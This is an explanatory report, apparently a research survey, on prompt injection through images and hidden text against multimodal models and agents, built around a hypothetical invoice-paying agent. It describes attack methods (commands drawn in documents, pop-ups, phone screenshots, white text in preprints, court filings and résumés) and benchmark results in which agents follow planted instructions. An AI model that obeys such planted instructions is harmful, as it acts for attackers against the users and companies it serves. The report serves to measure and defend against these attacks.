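In a second experiment, the researchers rendered 12,379 harmless instructions as images, trained three models to follow them, and then tested the models with injected commands in images. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points across the three models. This is good evidence that training a model to follow instructions in images makes it easier to hijack through images. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original gap, because the researchers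 did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text.

The gap also appears with audio. Giving two audio models the untrusted text as synthesized speech instead of typed text lowered the attack success rate from 27.3% to 1.3% in one and from 50.5% to 15.8% in the other. This fits the idea that training gives typed text a special status.

If that is right, the gap could shrink as models change. Developers want agents that can work from a screenshot, a form or a whiteboard sketch, and training models on these tasks teaches them that words in images can be instructions. A company that relied on Pictionary would have to retest it with every new model.

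### Pictionary does not stop attacks that arrive as images

Pictionary draws untrusted text as an image, which does nothing to the sentence in the invoice's diagram because that sentence is already an image. Zhang and colleagues state that Pictionary offers no protection against attacks delivered in images, such as screenshots and scanned PDFs, and they exclude these attacks from their study.

The Pictionary results for images are still relevant to the diagram because they show that many models tend not to act on plain drawn text. But in every test the attacker chose only the words, and the researchers' software, acting for the defender, drew them on a plain white page in a standard typeface. The supplier who draws the diagram controls the whole picture, and the Pictionary results don't measure how much that helps. The 0% for GPT-5.4 mini is therefore not the chance that it obeys a hostile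 image.

### Adding to an answer and replacing it

Liu and colleagues tested which injected commands still work when a document is given as an image instead of text. They planted the same command in a text version and a page-image version of each of 191 documents with questions. In the system prompt, they instructed the model to treat the document as untrusted. Obeying the append or format command meant adding a marker to the answer, either on a new line or in a set layout. Obeying the replace command meant giving a fixed phrase instead of the answer. The OCR comparison also used the append and format commands.

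The table gives the share of cases in which six models carried out the append and replace commands.

| Model | Append: text | Append: image | Replace: text | Replace: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% | 4.48% | 0.24% | 0% |
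| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 3.60% | 0% |

When Qwen3-VL-8B read pages as images, it rarely obeyed the append command but obeyed the replace command in more than three-quarters of cases. Testing only the append command would therefore make page images look like a nearly complete defense. Most of the other models obeyed the replace command less often than the append command, as one might expect, since replacing the answer overrides what the user asked for. It is unclear why Qwen3-VL-8B does the opposite.

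Gemini has the opposite weakness. It appended the marker in almost half of the image cases but hardly ever replaced the answer. An average over the three commands would hide both problems. For the invoice agent, appending might mean adding a line to its report to the clerk, and replacing might mean falsely stating that the invoice matches its order. Liu and colleagues didn't test tool calls, so their figures don't show how often either model would make a payment.

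The size of the gap is also a poor measure of safety by itself. Haiku 5.5 has almost no gap because it ignored nearly all the commands in both forms. GPT-5-nano has one of the largest gaps because it obeyed so many of the text commands.

Showing the models pages as images instead of text barely affected their answers to the original questions. Liu and colleagues then wrote harder questions that required two separate passages. On these, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text, and GPT-5-nano's was 89%, while three of the other models did no worse with images. A company that tested only simple questions could miss these drops.

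### Reading a command and following it

Liu and colleagues checked whether the models ignored commands in images because they couldn't read them. They looked at the 46 documents where Qwen had answered the question perfectly in both forms, so it could read those pages well enough to do its job. On these documents, it appended the marker in 72.39% of the text cases and 3.37% of the image cases.

The researchers also asked three models to copy the passage containing the command without obeying it. Gemini correctly copied 91% of the append commands in images, but acted on only 38% when answering the user's question. GPT-5-nano copied just over half and acted on none. Qwen copied two-thirds and also acted on none in this smaller set of 90 documents. So the models often ignored commands they could read and did what the user wanted.

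The copying test can understate what a model has read. When the researchers gave Qwen the replace command as text and asked it to copy the passage, it obeyed the command in 89 of 90 cases and so failed the test. A model that gives a poor transcript may have read the command and followed it, which is another reason not to use a model's own report of an image as a security check.

The OCR comparison described earlier led to the same conclusion, because Qwen obeyed a transcript with errors far more often than the page image it came from.

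### The user's permission changes the result

In another test, the page stayed the same and only the user's typed message changed. The user either permitted or prohibited the operation requested in the document, without restating it. When the user gave permission, Gemini carried out the append and format commands in every image. Qwen also followed commands in images much more often. GPT-5-nano followed nearly all the commands in text, but far fewer in images.

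This is how a useful agent should behave with the deployment diagram. But it also means that the modality gap offers the least protection in tasks like this one, where the user most needs it. If an outsider has added a box to the diagram, the user's request to "carry out this diagram" gives the model a reason to act on that box too. Low attack rates from tests where the user only asked a question about a document don't apply to this kind of task.

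The words were equally legible in both runs, so the effect of permission also confirms that the models could read many of the commands they had ignored.

### Presentation and repeated attempts

A low success rate can depend on how the command is presented. When Liu and colleagues changed the presentation but kept the same kind of request, Qwen appended the requested text in more than half of the image cases, compared with 5.01% in the main experiment. Coarser images made attacks less successful, but they also made Qwen worse at answering questions, so some of the reduction came from Qwen processing the images less accurately.

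Attackers can also try more than once. Liu and colleagues prepared several versions of each command, ranked them on one group of documents, and tried them in that order on another. For appending, Qwen's gap between text and images fell from 37 points after one attempt to 3 points after eight. Gemini's gaps for appending and formatting also largely closed, but GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images than through text.

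In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), attackers who adjusted the image based on the model's responses succeeded in 47% of cases on each of two undefended models and in 85% on a third. Someone sending a company a single invoice may get only one chance, but an attacker with access to the same model can practise elsewhere first. A test with one fixed command therefore shows only the company's minimum risk.

### Where the command sits inside the model

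Liu and colleagues had full access to Qwen's internals, so they could investigate how typed commands and commands drawn in an image influence the answer. A language model uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers can switch off attention to chosen positions and see whether the model still follows the command.

They did this on 48 documents. In the text version, they stopped all other positions from drawing on the command's tokens. In the image version, they did the same for the visual tokens that covered the command. As a control, they blocked an equal number of positions elsewhere in the document. The table gives the share of cases in which the model carried out the command exactly.

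| What the researchers blocked | Append: text | Append: image | Format: text | Format: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.63% | 53.13% | 83.33% | 79.17% |
| Other positions | 93.75% | 48.96% | 86.46% | 80.21% |
| The command's own positions | 0% | 46.88% | 0% | 76.04% |
| The whole page with the command | – | 0% | – | 0% |

Blocking the command's tokens stopped the attack completely when the command was in text, but made hardly any difference when it was in an image. The model still answered ordinary questions about as well as before, so the blocking had not simply broken the model.

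The likely explanation is the vision encoder. It compares all the patches on a page with one another before the language model receives them, so the visual token for an empty margin can contain information about a sentence in the middle of the page. Text tokens enter the language model separately, and the words of a typed command stay in their own places.

To test this, the researchers kept the command's own positions blocked and replaced the rest of the page's visual tokens with tokens from a clean copy. The model stopped obeying. When they instead used tokens from a copy whose command contained a different code, the model gave that code. The pages' pixels were identical outside the area of the command, so the tokens there could have differed only because the encoder had carried information from the command into them.

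Deleting the visual tokens that cover a hostile sentence in an image would probably not remove its content, since tokens from the rest of the page may still carry it. Software would have to paint over the sentence before the encoder processed the image. Liu and colleagues ran these experiments only on Qwen3-VL-8B, and other encoders may spread information less widely.

The result shows that a command drawn in an image isn't just a weaker version of a typed one. A model may not act on a drawn command even when it appears all over the page. The result doesn't explain why models obey commands in images less often.

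### False statements in images

Models obey instructions in images and in text at different rates, but an attacker can also mislead a model without giving it an instruction. If a supplier's diagram contains a wrong account number, for example, the outcome depends on whether the model accepts that number as correct.

In a related test, Lee and colleagues gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, either as text or as an image of the same text, and recorded how often each model adopted the passage's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 2.5 times as often with images on one set of questions and 1.6 times as often on another. Most open models showed only small differences, and two LLaVA models adopted the answer more often from text. So a model may be more likely to accept a claim when it appears in an image, even if it is less likely to follow an instruction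 presented that way.

When the text and the image gave different answers, reversing their order changed which one the model favoured in 8 of the 13 models on one set of questions and 6 on the other. GPT-5.4 favoured images more strongly when told to consider text and images together. The same conflict can arise in PDF services that send the model both the text layer and the page image. The services that Liu and Ming tested often repeated the text layer's false claims, but another model might favour the image, as might the same model if the order changed. If the account number in the payment terms differs from the one in the diagram, ordinary software should compare both with the supplier's record before the agent pays.

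## How are these attacks tested, and how often do they succeed?

Whether an invoice agent would act on the sentence in the diagram depends on the model, the software around it, the task and the attack, so a company can't look up the answer for its own agent. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because researchers define and count success differently.

### Designing a sound test

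Testers first need to state what the attacker controls and knows. For the invoice agent, they might assume that the attacker can put anything in a PDF but can't change the clerk's request, the system prompt or the tools. In Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, the attacker controls a pop-up and the page behind its button, knows how the defence works, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback. A 0% success rate for that attacker would be much stronger evidence that a defence works than a 0% rate for an attacker who only tries one fixed sentence.

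The planted instruction should ask for something harmless that is easy to detect. It can be a marker, such as an unusual word in the answer, or an action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. For the invoice agent, the action could be a payment through a dummy banking tool. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated computer containing a file of made-up bank details to see whether the agents would leak it. A marker is easier to score, but a model that adds a word to its answer might still refuse to make a payment, and the reverse is possible too.

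The testers then run the same task without the injection to check whether the agent sometimes pays the wrong account from a clean invoice. Without this control, those errors would count as successful attacks. A stricter control replaces the injection with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same box, so only the instruction differs.

Attack success and utility (whether the agent does its intended task) need separate scores. An agent that rejects every PDF has an attack success rate of 0% but can't do its job. An agent can also pay both the supplier and the attacker, which completes both the clerk's task and the attacker's. When Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary on DirectInject, they gave credit for utility only if the model answered all three questions about the document correctly, and they scored the unwanted tool call separately.

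Testers also need a way to judge each run. Cao and colleagues had three language models read the agent's log and vote. The majority agreed with human judges on 98% of decisions about whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and 95% of decisions about whether it had completed it. With errors of that size, a difference of two or three points between agents means little. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues instead checked page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs. For the invoice agent, the dummy banking tool's log would show whether the attack had succeeded.

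### Four outcomes behind one rate

When an agent doesn't carry out the planted instruction, the result looks the same whether the model resisted the instruction or never received it. A test can distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | How to recognise it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The text did not arrive | The words are missing from everything the harness sent to the model, in text or pixels | A new ingestion stack |
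| The model could not read it | The image arrived, but the model can't transcribe the words in a separate run | A sharper image or a better model |
| The model read it and ignored it | The model can transcribe the words but does only the user's task | A different wording or task |
| The model obeyed it | The log shows the marker or action | A defence or a better-trained model |

Only the third outcome is evidence that the model resists injection. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model can read the text of a harmful request from whether it refuses to comply. The transcription check can fail because a model may obey a command instead of copying it, as Qwen3-VL-8B did.

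In a hypothetical test of 200 invoices, the injected text doesn't reach the model in 100 cases and is too small to read in 50. The model reads the instructions but doesn't follow them in 45 cases, and follows them in five. The attack succeeds on 2.5% of all the invoices, but on 10% of those the model could read. If an update to the software that feeds pages to the model delivered every page at a legible size, the overall success rate could rise to 10% without any change in the model.

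For its browser tests, Anthropic chooses cases in which the model always sees the attack, so failing to reach the hostile page can't improve a model's score. In an earlier evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic addressed the same problem by calculating the success rate as a share of the attacks that each model encountered.

Studies also measure how far an agent gets in carrying out an attack. Cao and colleagues report separately how often an agent attempted the malicious task and how often it finished. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use three levels: the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, or completes the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file. Cao and colleagues found that UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, fell for the attacks but wasn't capable enough to complete the malicious tasks. Its completion rate alone would have made it look safe, though a more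 capable successor could be much more dangerous.

### VPI-Bench, an early measurement

VPI-Bench has 306 test cases on copies of five platforms. Cao and colleagues put a malicious instruction, such as to upload or delete a private file, in a pop-up on the copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, in a Messenger chat message, or in an email. The user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and then left it alone.

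The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents worked from screenshots and had full access to a machine, including its files and command line. Browser-use agents could act only in a web browser. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the malicious task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
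| Computer use: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer use: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser use: GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser use: GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser use: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser use: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
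| Browser use: Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser use: DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The paper's headline rates, up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents, come from these figures. The 51% is for Messenger, which had only 23 of the 306 cases across both kinds of agent.

The browser-use agents could also read the instruction as text in the page's HTML, so their rates don't measure injection through images. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, presumably got the instruction from the HTML. The computer-use rates are better evidence about injection through images, because those agents worked from screenshots.

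Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower rates in computer use. The defences may explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of agent also received different test cases and read the pages differently. On Amazon, Sonnet 3.7 did much worse in the browser than in computer use, but on Messenger it did much better, so other factors must have mattered too.

GPT-4o attempted 94.7% of the malicious tasks on the BBC pages but completed 49.1%. Of the two computer-use agents, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the attack in 64.4% of cases on Booking, and Sonnet 3.7 in 16.7%. On email, each recognised it in fewer than 16% of cases.

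The user's task also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user asked it to summarise them. Cao and colleagues think an instruction to send something seems more plausible to an agent that is already writing messages. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays invoices might be easier to hijack into making a payment than one that only summarises them.

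Developers have replaced most of these models since. The benchmark is more useful now for its method than for its percentages.

### MIRAGE and the single phone screenshot

Phones give a cleaner test of pixels, because many phone agents see only the screen. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, assumed an attacker who can write a comment, review, message or profile but can't alter the app, the phone or the agent. (Another 2026 paper called *MIRAGE* covers web agents.)

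Guo and colleagues started with 96 real screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Software found the places where users can post text, wrote text to lure the agent into a particular action, and drew it there in the app's style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots covering 11 attacker intents. Each agent received one screenshot and one harmless goal, then chose one action, such as a tap or a swipe. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's action instead of the correct one.

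| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.2% | 27.5–32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 26.3–31.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.6% | 26.0–31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 25.0% | 22.6–27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.0% | 20.6–25.5% |

The models differed by only seven points, while the app averages ranged from 20% for TikTok to 43% for Amazon. The attacker's intent made an even bigger difference. A single average for an agent therefore leaves out most of the variation that matters when choosing where to use it.

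The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their widths match what 1,111 independent tests would give, but the samples came from 96 screenshots and 353 combinations of screenshot and goal. An agent that misreads one screenshot may fail on every version of it.

It is also hard to tell how many of the successes were strictly prompt injections. The software rejected text that read as an explicit command, and it wrote each user goal so that user-posted content would be a plausible competing target. An agent might have tapped the attacker's text because it mistook the text for what the user wanted, not because it treated the text as an instruction. The success rate also includes any mistakes the agent would have made on the unaltered screenshot, so it is especially important in a test like this to run every case on that screenshot too.

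Because the test ended after one action, it doesn't show whether a wrong tap would lead to a completed purchase. A later confirmation screen might stop the attack, or a later comment might give the attacker another chance.

Guo and colleagues also had people rate how realistic the altered screenshots looked. The average was 3.02 out of 5, compared with 2.52 for the strongest earlier attack. But realism had almost no correlation with success (−0.03), so a screenshot that looks suspicious to a person is apparently about as likely to work on an agent as a convincing one.

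### Legibility in the Cisco study

In the Cisco study of harmful requests drawn as images, Balakrishnan and colleagues also measured the effect of making the text harder to read. They showed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B the prompts at 12 font sizes and with ten changes to the picture, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast. These results, too, concern whether a model refuses a user's request, not whether a third party can hijack it.

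Attacks mostly failed when the text was too small to read reliably. At the smallest size, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4o to 23.9% for Qwen. Once the text was comfortably legible, making it larger changed little. Heavy blur lowered the rate for all four models, to under 1% for Claude. Rotating the text roughly halved the rate for Mistral and barely affected GPT-4o. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to between 8% and 9% with rotation, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude, like GPT-4o, as less affected.

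An agent that receives a blurred or shrunken page may therefore look resistant only because it can't read the text. This is the second of the four outcomes, and the company would lose the protection as soon as it raised the image quality or switched to a model that reads blurred or small text better.

The researchers also used two separate models to measure the distance between each image's internal representation and that of its text. Attacks succeeded more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. But each correlation was calculated from about a dozen averages, and greater legibility probably both reduces the distance and makes attacks more successful.

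One condition, unaltered text at a medium font size, appears in two sets of the study's results, which shows how much the rates vary by chance. Qwen complied with 48.2% of the prompts in one set and 43.4% in the other, while Claude's rates were 16.4% and 18.0%. Differences of a few points between neighbouring font sizes therefore don't mean much. GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own.

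### What the developers' system cards report

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Recent cards contain the best public figures on the newest models, but each company chooses which tests of its own product to report.

In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports four sets of tests. One is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark draws on attacks from a public competition. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The other three sets tested attacks on coding, computer use and browsing. Attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and ten at each browser scenario.

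The table gives results for four Claude models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards. For Gray Swan, it shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The other columns show the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
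| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Even within one company's card, a model's rank in one setting doesn't predict its rank in another. Mythos 5 came second on Gray Swan's benchmark, yet nearly a third of the browser attacks worked on it. Sonnet 5 came last of the four on that benchmark but first in the browser tests.

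In Anthropic's tests, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with its strongest safeguards on. Anthropic considers the test attackers unrealistically strong because they could practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually can't do that, but they can invent attacks the testers didn't think of.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions only the improvement.

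OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against Astra in OpenAI's own automated tests, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks covering coding, computer use and tool use, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI ran this second test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

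In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, TechRepublic lists uploaded files among the ways injected instructions can reach an agent. It cautions that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

None of these figures is a success rate for instructions in images. Anthropic's browser attacks reach Opus 5 "via screenshots or page reads", and the card doesn't report results for the two separately. Its computer-use tests come closest, because the model operates a graphical interface, but they cover only 14 scenarios. The Astra card has a section on image inputs, but it tests whether the model refuses harmful requests that combine text and pictures. Neither card gives a separate rate for PDFs, which a company with an invoice agent would need.

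Gray Swan is the closest to an independent evaluator here, though it works closely with the developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe its large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Results from outside researchers can be less reassuring. In tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, adaptive attackers achieved their goal about 92% of the time on average against defended web agents. The attackers used pop-ups that looked like routine requests to sign in or accept a notification, and the screenshot did not show the harmful destination.

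### What no successes in 60 trials means

Suppose the company tests its agent on 60 hostile invoices and the agent resists them all. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher, since the agent may have resisted all 60 by chance.

If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

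(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 trials without a successful attack, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 5%. If the true rate were 4.9%, about one such test in 20 would still record no successful attacks. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, or 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 trials without a success.

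The same arithmetic applies to the browser tests with Anthropic's safeguards on. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, so the upper limit is about 2.3% of scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of about 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks on that scenario succeeded roughly one time in 13.

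The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. If the company tested the same sentence in 60 diagrams, it would learn how often that sentence works, but not how often an attacker would succeed with a different one.

### What a 2% rate means over 50 documents

A low rate per document can add up. If each hostile document has a 2% chance of succeeding and the documents are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is:

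1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

That is 64%. For ten documents the chance is about 18%, and for 200 about 98%.

This calculation assumes that 2% is the success rate for a single attempt and that all 50 documents contain attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If only one invoice in 1,000 contained an attack, and each attack had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack in 50 invoices would be about 0.1%.

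The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1% for one attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but Anthropic's card gives 20.0%. VentureBeat reported a more extreme case in February 2026. One attempt at hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once about 79% of the time, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried.

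Repeating an attack therefore tends to help an attacker less than the formula suggests, at least when the attempts are similar. The 64% figure is a reason for companies to take a 2% success rate seriously, but it is not a forecast.

### Why rates from different benchmarks can't be ranked

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable, even though both come from Gray Swan and cover 15 attempts. OpenAI used a larger and later set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so some of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra may come from the test. Astra also had safeguards enabled, while it isn't clear whether Opus 5 did.

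Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a successful attack. MIRAGE counts one wrong action on one screen, while VPI-Bench requires the agent to finish a task that may have several steps. Unlike AgentDojo, DirectInject counts a call to the unwanted tool even if the details are wrong. *AVERT* (2026), a paper about a defence against injection through images, uses different criteria for different tests. One test requires the answer to begin with a set phrase, another requires it to reproduce at least 80% of the attacker's text, and a third requires a tool call with the attacker's exact details. An average of those three success rates would have no clear meaning.

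A benchmark built from attacks that worked on earlier models will make those models look worse than new ones. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark because competitors had developed some of the attacks against that model.

Utility scores have the same problem. *AVERT* measures utility with general tests of image understanding, such as reading charts and solving maths problems. These tests can show that a defence hasn't damaged the model's ability to understand images, but not whether an agent under attack still pays the right supplier.

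The company can fairly compare two candidate agents itself by running both on the same invoices, with the same attacks, tools and number of attempts, and counting successes the same way. It should record the counts as well as the percentages, because one success in 14 scenarios and 71 in 1,000 are both about 7%, but the first count could easily have been zero or three by chance.

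## Where have such attacks been used or demonstrated?

People have hidden instructions for AI in academic papers, court filings and résumés, hoping to influence real decisions. In the best-documented cases, the instructions were text that software extracts from the file. The known attacks through pictures are demonstrations by researchers and security companies.

The table sorts the main cases by whether somebody aimed the attack at a real target and by how the words travelled.

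| Case | Real use or demonstration | How the words travelled | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints on arXiv, 2025 | Real use | Hidden text | Unknown |
| Court filings in Connecticut, 2026 | Real use | Hidden text | None, because the court didn't use AI to review filings |
| Résumés, 2019–2025 | Real use | Hidden text, mostly without instructions | Unknown |
| Peer-review tests, 2026 | Demonstration | Hidden text | ChatGPT and Gemini nearly always complied |
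| Algebra quiz, 2026 | Demonstration | Hidden text | Two assistants solved an extra problem |
| Picture shown to GPT-4V, 2023 | Demonstration | Pixels | The model obeyed |
| InkJect, 2026 | Demonstration | Pixels | Four models obeyed, according to the company that sells protection |

Hidden text is easier for someone applying for a job or filing a motion. Any word processor can turn type white and leave the page looking normal, whereas people can usually see a sentence in a picture. The pattern also reflects where people have looked. The résumé study searched only the text that software could extract from each file, so it would have missed an instruction inside an embedded picture.

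### Hidden prompts in preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before peer review. According to Search Engine Journal, the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and the instructions were for any AI reviewing the paper to be positive about it. The instructions targeted reviewers who paste a manuscript into a chatbot instead of reading it.

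In a later commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, Zhicheng Lin identified 18 affected manuscripts. Some contained blunt commands, while others contained detailed evaluation criteria that looked real but would produce a favourable review. One team replaced its paper, saying only that it had corrected improper content.

It isn't known whether any of these prompts got a paper accepted. Tests published a year later suggest the prompts could have influenced a chatbot's review. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 real papers and collected 42,000 outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. Search Engine Journal reports that instructions to review a paper favourably worked more than 98% of the time on both systems.

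That is far above the 0–2% that Ye and colleagues measured for plain commands hidden in web pages. One possible reason is that the user has already asked for a review, so a request for a kind one only has to change the model's assessment, not make it start a new task or call a tool. If so, it might be easier to get the invoice agent to approve a doubtful invoice than to send money to a new account.

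### A sanction in Connecticut

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a bariatric surgery company without a lawyer, filed court documents with instructions in tiny white type. The instructions told any AI model that read the documents to agree with them, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The judge or a member of court staff (accounts differ) noticed that two of the filings had more white space than his others. The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text, but he hid more in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip.

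*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from the decision Judge Walter Spader Jr. issued on 6 August. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions hadn't affected any ruling, but Spader punished the attempt. He compared it to an ex parte communication, in which one side speaks to the judge without the other side knowing, and said Elliott could have written about AI in plain, visible words.

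Connecticut had recently adopted a court rule requiring people to verify an AI tool's output before they file it. Spader pointed out that such a rule addresses unreliable output, such as invented cases, but doesn't cover tampering with the input to somebody else's tool. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

Elliott may continue his case but must file on paper, in person. QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) quotes Spader calling this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". Filing on paper removes the text layer, and white type leaves no ink on the page. But Elliott told 404 Media that light grey text could survive on paper and in the clerk's scan. The instruction would then be in the scan's pixels instead of the text layer, and OCR might turn it back into text.

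404 Media also asked ChatGPT to decide one of Elliott's motions. ChatGPT ruled against him, and when the reporters asked about a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. This was a single test with no clean copy for comparison, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT would have ruled without the hidden text. ChatGPT gave this explanation only after a leading question, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence.

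In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) describe what they believe was the first US court sanction for a prompt injection aimed at a court. They also describe a Brazilian case from May 2026, in which hidden instructions targeted an AI system that the court used. The tribunal fined two lawyers 10% of the claim's value and referred them for discipline.

According to Bush and Gray, the immediate danger for most lawyers comes from the documents they receive. An opponent's filing or expert report may contain hidden text that skews an AI summary, and the lawyer may rely on the summary without opening the original. A clerk who receives suppliers' invoices faces the same risk.

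Incident records can include attempts that had no effect. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the Connecticut case, *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), although no AI system at the court read the filings.

### Nearly 200,000 résumés

The best evidence on how common hidden text is comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés that the recruitment software company hireEZ had collected between 2019 and 2025. Their detector used fixed rules to find text that a person could hardly see. A language model then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

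The researchers describe the 1% as a conservative lower bound, but the real share could be slightly below 1% or several times higher. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 86.1% of the flagged résumés were genuine cases. If that holds for the whole collection, the count falls to about 1,750, or 0.9%. They also inspected 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of such résumés.

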